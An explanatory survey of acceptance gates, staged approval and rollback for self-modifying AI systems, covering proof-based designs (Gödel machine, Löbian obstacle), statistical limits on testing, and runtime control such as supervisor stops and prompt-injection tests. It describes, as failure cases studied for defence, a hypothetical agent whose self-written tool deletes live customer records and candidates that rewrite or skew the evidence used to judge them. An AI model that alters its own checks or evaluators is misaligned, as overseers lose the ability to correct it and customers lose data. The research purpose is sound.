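# Safety gates, staged approval and automatic rollback for self-modifying AI systems: what guarantees are realistic

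## What gates, staged approval and rollback are meant to do

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes or proposes to its own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights (the numerical parameters learned in training). Engineers rely on three mechanisms to keep bad changes from doing damage. An acceptance gate is the rule or check that determines whether a changed version replaces the one in use. Staged approval means releasing a change in steps and requiring evidence or consent before each next step. Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a change has gone into use.

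The idea of a program that rewrites itself and the question of who checks its changes are both several decades old. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that EURISKO, an early-1980s program that edited its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to prune the unproductive ones by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, replaces the user's check with a mathematical proof. The machine rewrites its code only once it has proved that the change raises its expected utility. In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his collaborators had also developed a way to undo self-modifications by backtracking through them.

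Most current self-modifying systems are built around a large language model and test their changes instead of proving anything about them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and scores the new versions on benchmarks. The matter is somewhat urgent because several leading AI companies report that models write most of their new code, though Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, know of no disclosed system that designs its own successors.

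### What a system can change

The main distinction is between changes to the model's weights and changes to the harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around a fixed model. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as a slower but more stable way to consolidate a gain.

Prompts and memory entries are text, so a reviewer can compare the new version with the old one, but only running the system will show how the change affects its behaviour. Ordinary software tests work on tools and code because a tool has defined inputs and outputs. However, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, warn that a changed output or a piece of shared state can spread a fault well beyond the edited module. Control logic is even harder to check, because a new rule for scheduling work or recovering from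 errors changes what unedited components receive.

Direct inspection mostly fails for weights, because a retrained model differs from its predecessor in a vast number of parameters at once. Wei and colleagues note that tracing a difference in behaviour to its cause can take additional controlled experiments. Anyone who kept the old weights can easily restore them, but removing one bad lesson while keeping the rest of the training is much harder. Deleting a bad memory entry may also not be enough, because the system may already have derived new skills or cached data from it, and these remain after the deletion.

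At every layer, Wei and colleagues keep the final assessment of a change outside the part that the system is allowed to edit. Otherwise, the system could rewrite the assessment, and the gate would not constrain it.

### One change, from proposal to rollback

A hypothetical coding agent repairs bugs for 500 business customers. Many of its repairs fail because earlier test runs leave old records in the customer's test database, and those records break the next run. The proposer, the part of the system that suggests changes (usually a language model), reads the logs of these failures and rewrites the tool that starts the tests so that it first deletes every record older than a day. The rewritten version is the candidate, and the version in use is the incumbent.

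The proposer may already have fitted its change to the few failures it has just seen. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) points to a subtler danger. A candidate can alter the mechanism that will later produce the evidence about it, for instance by changing the output format that an evaluator reads.

The operator freezes the candidate and runs both versions on the same 400 repair tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy with no connection to live systems. The incumbent completes 61% of them and the candidate 70%. Part of such a gap could come from chance, a scoring program biased toward the candidate's style, or tasks that the proposer had already seen. Lonkar reserves a set of audit tasks to guard against the last of these, but the set no longer counts as fresh once its results feed into a revision. The problem in this example, though,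 is that the sandbox database holds only test records, so deleting old ones does no harm there.

A greedy gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a test set, so it lets the change through on the nine points alone. A stricter gate also requires that tasks which used to work still work, and that every safeguard holds. A safeguard is a rule or check inside the system that prevents a particular harm. Lonkar makes such checks mandatory (tool permissions, limits on data access, required human approvals), so no score can make up for a failed one. But this company's list has no rule about deletion, so the candidate passes the stricter gate too.

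The next stage is the canary, the small share of users, machines or tasks that receives a change first. Here it is ten of the 500 customers, chosen at random. Suppose five of the 500 have mistakenly pointed their test tool at their live database. About 90% of the time, the ten will include none of those five, so the canary will probably not reveal the problem. For an agent that can modify records, Lonkar thinks a shadow mode (the candidate runs on real requests, but its actions take no effect) or human approval of its actions may be more appropriate than live execution. The candidate must also stay unchanged throughout, so that the version being observed is the one that passed the audit.

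As the release widens to 50 customers, the chance of reaching at least one of the five rises to 41%, and at 250 customers it is 97%. At some point during the rollout, the tool empties a live table. The company has set a rollback trigger, a measured condition that starts a rollback without a human decision, but the trigger depends on crash rates, and missing records don't cause crashes. A day passes before a customer complains. A trigger can also fire on random noise, especially when it repeatedly checks a statistic designed to be checked once.

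Rollback then restores the old tool, provided that the rollback code works. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for canary releases on robots and other embodied agents, describes how a naive implementation would mark a canary job as failed but leave the provisional version active. Even a successful rollback leaves the customer's records deleted, because restoring a configuration does not reverse the actions taken under it. Lonkar therefore asks operators to identify irreversible actions before they enable a candidate and to prepare compensating actions, in this case a restore from backup.

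### Wrong decisions at the gate

A gate makes a false acceptance when it accepts a change it should have rejected, and a false rejection when it rejects a change it should have accepted. Which decisions count as errors depends on the criterion. The gate was right to accept the deletion tool if the criterion is "completes more repairs", but it made a false acceptance if the criterion is "does no harm to customers". Error rates from two studies are therefore comparable only when both studies count the same thing as an error.

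Lonkar adds a third outcome, the inconclusive test, in which the data neither clear the threshold nor establish a real loss. The incumbent stays in place, as after a rejection, but the log should record that the test was inconclusive. Guarding against false acceptance tends to make this outcome more common. In Lonkar's simulation, which used artificial data and no real agent, harmful candidates lowered the true score by 0.10 while a biased evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25. A gate that used the evaluator's scores without correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A gate that first measured the evaluator's bias on separate data accepted no harmful candidates. However, it accepted only 66% of the beneficial candidates with 5,000 observations per sample, and needed 20,000 to accept all of them.

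A gate can measure whether a change improves a score without measuring whether the change is safe. Part of this difference shows up even in task performance. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let agents write rules for their own future behaviour after a failure. Where possible, an external gate replayed earlier sessions under the new rule. It kept the rule only if a score on the original failure rose by at least 0.05 and no measured score on any replayed case fell by 0.05 or more. Replay led to 383 rejections. In 211 of them (55%), the rule had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

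The extent of such damage is unknown because each round replayed at most two of the protected cases. The scores also measured only task performance, so a rule that leaked a password while finishing every task would have passed.

### How small errors add up

A self-modifying system goes through the cycle many times. If each of 200 accepted changes has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. That chance reaches about 50% by the 69th change. To hold it to 5% across all 200, the gate would have to reduce the chance per change to roughly 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

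The assumption of independence probably fails for real changes that come from one proposer and pass one gate, because they share blind spots. The expected number of harmful changes is still two, but the harmful changes are more likely to occur together. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that none of the 200 changes is harmful and a 1% chance that all of them are.

Changes can also combine to cause damage that none of them causes alone. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, the agent's advantage over an unmodified copy fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Most of those rules had passed a replay test, and every one had passed the gate individually. It was not possible to tell from the data whether the rules conflicted or just took up too much of the model's input.

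Tolerated losses accumulate more predictably. If a gate allows each candidate to be half a percentage point worse than the incumbent on a protected skill, twenty changes can lower that skill by up to ten points without any one of them breaking the rule. Wei and colleagues show more generally that the total loss on an old task is at most the sum of the allowances granted since. Lonkar proposes comparing protected skills with a fixed reference version instead of the latest incumbent, and requiring any replacement of the reference to pass its own test.

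### What a clean test shows

Operators don't know the 1% in advance. They have to estimate it from tests, and tests for harm usually find none. If harm occurs with probability p in each trial, the probability that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is at least 5% is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is therefore about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts with a harm rate of 1% and similarly finds that an evaluator needs 299 trials to keep the risk of a false certificate below 5%.

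Drug-safety specialists use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says its origin is unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, lists two questions to ask about every report of zero events: how thoroughly the researchers searched for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. The sandbox tests of the deletion tool did not search for harm thoroughly enough. The three hundred clean runs put an upper bound on the rate of harm in a sandbox without live data, but not in the customers' databases.

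Testing for rare harms takes a daunting number of trials. Showing that each change meets the 0.026% limit required for 200 changes takes about 11,700 clean trials per change. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts can barely distinguish a system with a harm rate of 0.1% from one with half that rate, since the riskier system would produce the same clean result 0.77 times as often. At a harm rate of 1%, however, the same 520 prompts are good evidence.

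The trials must also be roughly independent and resemble real use, but published figures often lack the detail a reader would need to check this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that some developers count tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and such counts cannot simply be used as n in the formula. A 0% reported without a denominator may even be a nonzero rate that was rounded down.

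### Four kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for at least four different things, and the deletion tool can serve for all of them.

A proof about a formal model might show that, under the database's written permission rules, the tool can never delete anything outside tables marked as test data. A sound verifier, which accepts a change only if it has proved a stated property of that change, gives this kind of assurance. The assurance holds equally for the first change and the two-hundredth. It does not protect a customer who has marked a live table as test data, because the model does not include that mistake.

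A statistical bound is an upper limit on a rate or an average that holds at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Wei and colleagues give a typical bound for a gate that examines up to K candidates in each of T rounds and tests each round's candidates on m fresh, independent tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's true change in loss exceeds the measured change by more than √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m). With five candidates in each of 200 rounds, 1,000 tasks per round and δ at 5%, that margin is 14 percentage points, so the gate has to reject any candidate whose measured improvement is smaller.

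The guarantees depend on their assumptions. When Lonkar deliberately measured the evaluator's bias on unrepresentative data, the careful gate from the earlier simulation accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The formula was still correct, but its conditions no longer held. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task. It identifies the main risk of these bounds as readers mistaking them for unconditional safety claims, since audits do not test the assumptions.

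An observed test result is a record of what happened in a set of runs, such as 300 runs with no lost records. Tayebati and colleagues' gate produces this kind of result. Its verdict comes from at most five replayed sessions, and they did not measure whether a second replay would give the same verdict. Such a result becomes a statistical bound only if someone can justify how the runs were sampled.

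A promise about procedure commits people to certain actions. For example, a company might promise that no change will reach more than ten customers before an engineer signs off on it. Outsiders can audit whether the engineer signed. But the company can keep this promise and still release the deletion tool if the engineer's only evidence is that the success rate rose from 61% to 70%.

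## Formal proof as the condition for a change

If a gate accepts only changes that come with a mathematical proof, its reliability depends on the assumptions behind the proofs and does not have to be estimated from tests. The most ambitious design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which can rewrite every part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*).

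### How the Gödel machine works

The machine begins with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor at its job, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it takes as true without proof. Schmidhuber sorts them into six groups:

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms state which inputs count as reward and what computations and actions cost.
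- Environment axioms limit how the outside world can respond to the machine's outputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.
- Initial-state axioms describe the machine's own starting code.
- Utility axioms define the goal, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and it gives more running time to those with a higher initial probability, typically the shorter ones. A program can extend a proof only by copying in an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current memory as an observed fact, so no invalid step can enter the proof. The same program also writes a candidate rewrite.

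The machine executes the candidate when the last line of the proof is the target theorem. In simplified notation, this is

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t),

where u is the expected utility from time t onward. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps its present code and goes on searching for other rewrites. The candidate therefore has to beat everything the incumbent could expect to gain by waiting, including better candidates that it might find later. A greedy gate ignores those later candidates. This is why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search procedure.

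The proof only has to establish which of the two utilities is larger. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the short time it takes, even if nobody can calculate either utility.

Schmidhuber also intends one proof to cover later self-changes. Utility includes all reward until the end of the machine's life, so a rewrite that led to a destructive rewrite a year later would lower the total, and the target theorem would be false. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. If this works, it avoids the small error probabilities that build up across 200 tested changes.

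A Gödel machine ignores every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some good rewrites are out of reach even with unlimited computing power. Others have proofs that are too long to find in time. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely accept unproved changes on the basis of tests, and many of those changes are good. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) observes that practical self-improving systems have replaced proofs with statistical approximations. Statistical Gödel Machines, for instance, accept a change if it passes a statistical test. Schmidhuber himself co-authored *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang,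 Piękos and colleagues), which presents one such practical system as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. Schmidhuber concedes that real hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic machine would prove statements that hold with a stated probability. The environment is harder to describe than the hardware, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls logical certainty an illusion because a proof-based agent must still assume a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. Mistakes in the utility axioms may be the most dangerous, because the machine would use valid proofs to pursue the wrong goal. If utility counted completed repairs but not customers' records, a Gödel machine could correctly prove that it should install the deletion tool from the earlier example.

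### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can take any program and always finish with the right answer about whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, such as performing better than the incumbent. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what the program computes and not on how the program is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

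*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no acceptance gate can always reach a verdict, accept every improvement and accept nothing else. Suppose such a gate existed and the incumbent system failed at some task. One could write a candidate that runs the gate on the candidate's own code, then fails at the task if the verdict is "accept" and succeeds if it is "reject". (A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) If the gate accepts this candidate, it accepts a failure, and if it rejects the candidate, it rejects an improvement. Randomizing the verdicts doesn't help. If a randomized gate erred at most a third of the time, one could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict, which would produce the perfect gate already shown to be impossible.

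This result rules out only a gate that makes neither false acceptances nor false rejections. A gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. The Gödel machine takes a less extreme version of this approach. It keeps its current program unless it has a finished proof, which it can always check.

Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues confirm that limits help, because a gate that runs each candidate for a fixed time can try every candidate on a finite list and will find an improvement if the list contains one. But "improvement" here means a better score within the time limit. They also construct a chain of accepted updates in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls.

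### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises when the candidate is itself a reasoner. Suppose the incumbent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and the candidate is a faster version that will also act on what it proves in T. The incumbent can't check each of the candidate's future decisions in advance, because the candidate is useful precisely for reaching conclusions that the incumbent hasn't reached. It needs a general principle that whatever T proves is true. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Then T would have to prove

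□φ → φ

for every statement φ. Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ itself. Now let φ be "0 = 1". If T vouched for its own proofs of this statement, it would prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the general lesson that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer.

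Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying tiling agents, which create successors of the same kind as themselves. LessWrong's glossary entry *tiling agents* describes the underlying question as how the original agent can trust its successors to keep similar goals. A formal system can prove the reliability of a suitably weaker one, so the incumbent could approve a candidate that reasons with weaker axioms. That candidate could then approve only a still weaker one. If the first system is ten such steps above the weakest usable one, the chain ends after ten changes.

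Löb's theorem complicates Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers all later changes. To prove that a rewritten machine will make only good rewrites, the present machine seems to need a general proof that its own reasoning is sound, which the theorem rules out if its axioms are consistent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such a machine cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it assumes consistent axioms and concerns only the rewrites that the machine accepts. But the machine may be able to accept few rewrites of its own reasoning.

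The same 2013 paper proposes letting the successor think but not act as a way around this. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean preventing it from rewriting part of its source code. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, arrived at a similar restriction through engineering. Their system, which learned to hold a spoken dialogue by observing people, rewrites much of itself without proofs. But it cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because a change there could let it overstep the limits its designers set. That part then cannot improve without human help, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

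Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

A third approach replaces proof with degrees of confidence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that an estimator which can revise its conclusions could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. A better-developed method is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares these probabilities to share prices, which move as a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. But researchers haven't settled when one such reasoner should trust another. *Abram Demski*, a mentor's page at the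 research training programme MATS, lists that question as a project. A gate built this way would also lack the certainty that was the reason for wanting proofs.

### Proofs of narrow properties

Proof works much better when the property is modest. George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from an untrusted source. The receiver publishes a safety rule, and the producer sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule. The receiver works out from the program's text what must be true for the program to obey the rule, and checks that the proof establishes it. Checking a proof is mechanical and usually quick, even when finding it is hard. The receiver doesn't have to trust the producer, so a language model could write both the program and the proof.

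Suppose a gate requires proof that a module never writes outside its directory. A self-modifying agent proposes a module that saves reports. The module appends a file name it receives to the path /srv/reports/ and writes there. It contains a single write instruction, so the proof only has to show that the path stays inside /srv/reports/ for every possible name. But the name "../billing/invoices" leads to /srv/billing/invoices, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects the module.

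The proposer then adds a line that stops the module unless the name contains only letters and digits. The proof now takes only a few steps. The module reaches the write instruction only if the name has no dots or slashes, and without them the path can't leave the directory. The proof covers every name, including those no tester would have tried.

Rice's theorem still applies, so no checker can correctly classify every possible module as safe or unsafe. The gate can still work by rejecting some safe modules, which the proposer can often rewrite in a form that is easier to prove safe. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise as long as the checker stays fixed, because the checker never has to rely on the module's own reasoning.

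The proof still depends on its assumptions. If the directory contains a symbolic link (a file name that points to another location), a write to a harmless-looking name can land outside the directory unless the proof also covers links. The rule also permits the module to overwrite every report with nonsense. Changes to weights are harder to cover because nobody knows how to express "gives safe advice" as a formula about billions of numbers. However, a Lipschitz ball verifier can accept new weights that are provably close enough to a known safe set.

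### Antaḥkaraṇa, a partly machine-checked runtime

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, applies narrow verification to Antaḥkaraṇa, a whole agent runtime (the software layer through which agents act). Soni writes the acceptance tests for each new capability before building it, and reruns all earlier tests at every change. The first version passed six release gates, numbered G7 to G12.

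| Gate | Claim under test | Result that Soni reports |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Engineers can reconstruct any past decision, and rollback takes under a second | Exact replay and complete rollback |
| G8 | Instructions planted in the agent's input never cause a real action | All 432 attacks failed |
| G9 | The system learns from feedback without loosening its own limits | Missed detections fell to zero on three test sets, with no false alarms |
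| G10 | A supervisor can stop any agent within one time step | No actions after a stop |
| G11 | Customers who share the system cannot read each other's data | Decryption across customers failed |
| G12 | No action bypasses the central control | True in all 291 states of a model |

Most of these are ordinary test results. By the rule of three, 432 failed attacks imply a success rate below about 0.7% for such attacks, but only if the attacks were independent and typical of real ones.

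G12 is different because it includes an exhaustive check. When a model drafts an action, a learned component scores its risk, and a separate component called the control ring uses the score to reach a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the ring issues a single-use token for that specific action, and the component that carries out actions cannot act without one. Soni wrote a small formal model of this design and used a program to check every state the formal model can reach. No action occurred without a valid token in any of the 291 states. The program also confirmed that no token works twice and that agents do nothing after a supervisor stops them. To show that the checker could detect faults, Soni ran it on three deliberately broken models, and it found a violation in each within eight steps. According to the paper's abstract, six safety rules held across all later releases, but the account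 of the 291-state check covers only the three described here.

The gap between the model and the running code is considerable. The model covers the token logic at a small scale and leaves out the learned component that scores risk. If that component rates a harmful action as safe, the ring issues a valid token and the harm occurs even though the proved property still holds. Soni replays execution traces through the model to detect where the code has diverged from it. The model accepted a million legal traces and rejected one illegal trace, but the million were synthetic, so they are weak evidence of how the real code behaves. Monitors in the live system check only a sample of events. Soni acknowledges that these measures reduce the gap but don't close it.

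The treatment of self-modification is sensible. At G12, the system can propose changes only to its policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a list of blocked actions. The proposal format cannot refer to the code that evaluates proposals. Changes that tighten the policy take effect automatically after passing the tests, while any change that loosens it needs human approval. In the demonstration, the system lowered its risk threshold for notifying someone from 0.80 to 0.59.

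A later release also lets the system improve its own abilities. Soni used another small model to check the new gate's decision logic, including the rule that it adopts a change only after a verified gain, over all 72 combinations of inputs. The check shows that the gate decides correctly if the measured gain is real, but testing has to establish whether it is. In one run, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

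Soni built the runtime, wrote its tests and reported the results, and describes this self-grading as the paper's fundamental limitation. The code and tests are public, so others can repeat the checks. Soni also planned a live deployment with pass marks fixed in advance and an open contest for outside attackers, but neither had finished when the paper appeared.

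## Mathematical limits on gates that estimate whether a change is safe

Most gates have no proof to check, so they use evidence such as a candidate's test scores or a summary of its weights to estimate whether it is safe. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect gate for arbitrary programs but leaves open how often an imperfect one must err. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that over a long enough run, a gate that estimates safety either lets too much harm through or almost stops accepting changes. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests the argument on simulated robots and one language model. Both papers are single-author preprints with no record of peer review.

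### Two conditions that pull against each other

Let f be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts at a given step, and a the share of safe changes that it accepts. For a gate that runs forever, Scrivens requires the sum of f over all steps to be finite, which leaves some chance that no unsafe change ever gets through. Scrivens also requires the sum of a to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes.

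Either condition is trivial alone, since a gate can reject everything or accept everything. They conflict when safe and unsafe changes can look alike to the gate. Suppose that no piece of evidence is more than 20 times as likely to come from a safe change as from an unsafe one. Then a can never exceed 20f, so a finite total for f forces a finite total for a. In many realistic cases the ratio has no upper limit, but very high ratios are rare. Scrivens uses a standard result, Hölder's inequality, to get a weaker bound for these cases:

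a ≤ C × f^β

The constants C and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is always below 1.

For example, suppose the gate scores each candidate, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The bound then holds with C = 2.72 and β = 2/3. If the gate becomes stricter over time, so that f = 1/n² at step n, the values of f add up to 1.64, and the values of a add up to at most 2.72 times the sum of 1/n^(4/3), or about 9.8. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten of them on average, however long it ran.

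Scrivens proves the conflict for every schedule in which f falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Slower schedules, such as f = 1/(n ln² n), can be an exception. The values of this f have a finite total, but the values of f^β do not, because f falls so slowly. With bell-shaped scores, the best possible gate then meets both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges the exception but considers the faster schedules the ones that matter in practice.

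### One million proposals

A second theorem covers any finite number of proposals and has no such exception. Take one million proposals and a total risk budget of 1, meaning that the values of f may add up to 1. The best plan is to spend the budget evenly, so the gate may accept one in a million unsafe changes at each step. On a bell curve, this puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. If the average safe change scores one standard deviation higher than the average unsafe one, it still falls 3.75 short of the threshold. The accepted share of safe changes is

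Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.000001) + 1) ≈ 0.000087,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. Over a million proposals, that makes about 87 accepted changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier that makes no false acceptances and accepts half of all safe changes.

The 87 is the expected number if every proposal is safe. If half are safe, the gate accepts about 44. Scrivens also counts every accepted safe change as useful, whether or not it improves anything. A budget of 1 is fairly permissive, since the chance of at least one false acceptance would be 63% if every proposal were unsafe.

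The ceiling that Scrivens calls universal holds for every way of spending the risk budget, but only for a given separation between safe and unsafe changes. The result is extremely sensitive to that separation, which is an input to the formula. The last column below assumes that a single test gives a separation of 1 and that further tests have independent errors.

| Separation, in standard deviations | Safe changes accepted per million | Tests per candidate |
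|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,950 | 4 |
| 3 | 39,800 | 9 |
| 4 | 226,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 894,000 | 36 |

At a separation of 6 and with the same risk budget, the gate accepts roughly 890,000 of a million safe changes, more than the hypothetical verifier accepts.

### More evidence per candidate

The last column follows from averaging k independent tests, which makes the random error √k times smaller than that of one test and the separation √k times larger. To accept half of all safe changes in the million-proposal example, the gate needs a separation of 4.75, or 23 tests per candidate. With a trillion proposals and the same total budget, it needs 50 tests per candidate. The number of tests per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of proposals.

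Even on a fast schedule, an estimating gate can therefore satisfy both conditions and avoid the impossibility theorem by giving later candidates slightly more tests. The extra evidence improves the trade-offs available between f and a, and tests based on accumulated evidence work this way. Scrivens argues that adaptive gates can't escape the theorem because adapting only changes which trade-off the gate picks from a fixed set, but that argument applies to gates that adapt only their threshold.

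On three simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091. At those values, the formula allows between one and two accepted changes per million, hardly better than accepting one in a million at random. The classifiers read only the controllers' weights, or summaries such as the average weight and the size of each weight matrix, and had no data on how the robots moved. On the simulated running robot, all five classifiers accepted unsafe changes at a slightly higher rate than safe ones. The low separations are good evidence against judging a neural network by such summaries, but little evidence about gates that run the candidate and measure its behavior.

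In the same paper, Scrivens also gave complete simulations to three gates that did run the candidate. Two accepted no unsafe changes and still accepted many safe ones, while the third kept making errors. Scrivens objects that the two successful gates were in effect running the full safety check, which the gate was supposed to avoid because of the resources it requires. That objection is fair, but it implies that such a gate is possible with enough resources.

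The number of test runs needed can be large when harm is rare. Suppose an unsafe change causes visible harm once in 1,000 uses, and a safe change never does. A gate that requires 13,800 clean runs has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting the unsafe change, and it accepts every safe one. Testing a million candidates this way takes 13.8 billion runs.

More testing also can't distinguish an unsafe candidate from a safe one if both behave identically in the tests. In the sandbox, the deletion tool from the earlier example behaves exactly like a harmless tool, so its separation is zero, and multiplying it by √k leaves it at zero. Other unsafe candidates lie so close to the safety threshold that no practical number of tests will distinguish them from safe ones. Accepting these candidates does little damage if harm increases gradually past the threshold, but Scrivens's totals count them the same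 as catastrophic ones.

### Accepting only what lies close to a safe version

Scrivens's proposed escape is a ball verifier. It starts from weights that a full check has found safe with some room to spare. For a robot, this margin might be the smallest distance between its path and any obstacle. The verifier also needs a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far the behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the weights. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate's distance from the safe weights is less than

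radius = margin / Lipschitz constant.

A change within that radius can't shift the path far enough to reach an obstacle. In one experiment, a controller with 240 weights kept its robot 0.326 units from the nearest obstacle. Dividing that distance by the constant, 44.6, gives a radius of 0.0073. Checking a candidate took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation. All 500 proposed changes were within the radius, and none was unsafe.

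However, these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones Scrivens used to test the classifiers. At the classifiers' step size, the ball verifier accepted no changes. Scrivens makes larger changes by chaining small ones together. The system moves to the best point it has found inside the ball, repeats the full check there, and draws a new ball.

The difference between classifying and verifying also doesn't explain how the verifier avoids the bound. The verifier is itself a yes-or-no rule applied to weights, and Scrivens says that the bound constrains any such rule. The bound assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the information the gate reads. In Scrivens's setup, each complete set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so there is no overlap when a gate reads all the weights. Overlap arises when the gate reads a summary that safe and unsafe weights can share. One of Scrivens's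 classifiers read all 240 weights and labelled its 1,000 training examples perfectly, yet accepted many unsafe changes. Its failure shows how hard the safe region is to learn from examples, a difficulty the theorem does not explain. The ball verifier adds outside knowledge about how behaviour depends on weights.

### Proven and estimated constants

The guarantee is unconditional only when someone has proved the Lipschitz constant. Scrivens proved it for small controllers with up to 17,408 weights, and only for a fixed list of start and target positions. For the largest controller, the proven constant was 6,533, while the estimate from random trials was 8.5. The provably safe radius is therefore about 0.00003, nearly 800 times smaller than the 0.024 implied by the estimate. The step sizes that Scrivens reports as workable match the larger, estimated radius.

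The controllers that improved through chaining also relied on estimated constants. In one of five runs on a simulated arm with obstacles, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. A sound verifier can't accept an unsafe change, so at least one of the estimates must have been wrong.

For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, Scrivens reports only a conditional guarantee. Scrivens left the original weights fixed and trained small add-on matrices with 147,456 adjustable numbers, a method called LoRA. Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below 32.6. That limit was twice the value after fine-tuning, which left a margin of 16.3. Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant from 100 random probes and multiplied it by five for safety, which gave 0.168.

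The formula gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All 50 random changes inside that ball were safe, and the verifier's estimated acceptance rate for safe changes was 35%. Fifty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and random changes may not resemble those that training produces. Outside the ball, 8 of 100 changes were unsafe, all of them more than 1.5 radii away. If any of these lay within 97, the estimated constant was too small for that distance, and a verifier using the uncapped radius would have accepted an unsafe change.

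The companion experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights. With a safety check of ten prompts, the ball verifier accepted 158 of 200 training steps without running the check, and the other 42 passed it. When Scrivens extended the check to 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checked candidates failed, and the final model scored 0.98, which was unsafe by the experiment's criterion. Scrivens had calculated the radius using a margin of 1.0, the full range of the score, although failing a single prompt was enough to make the model unsafe.

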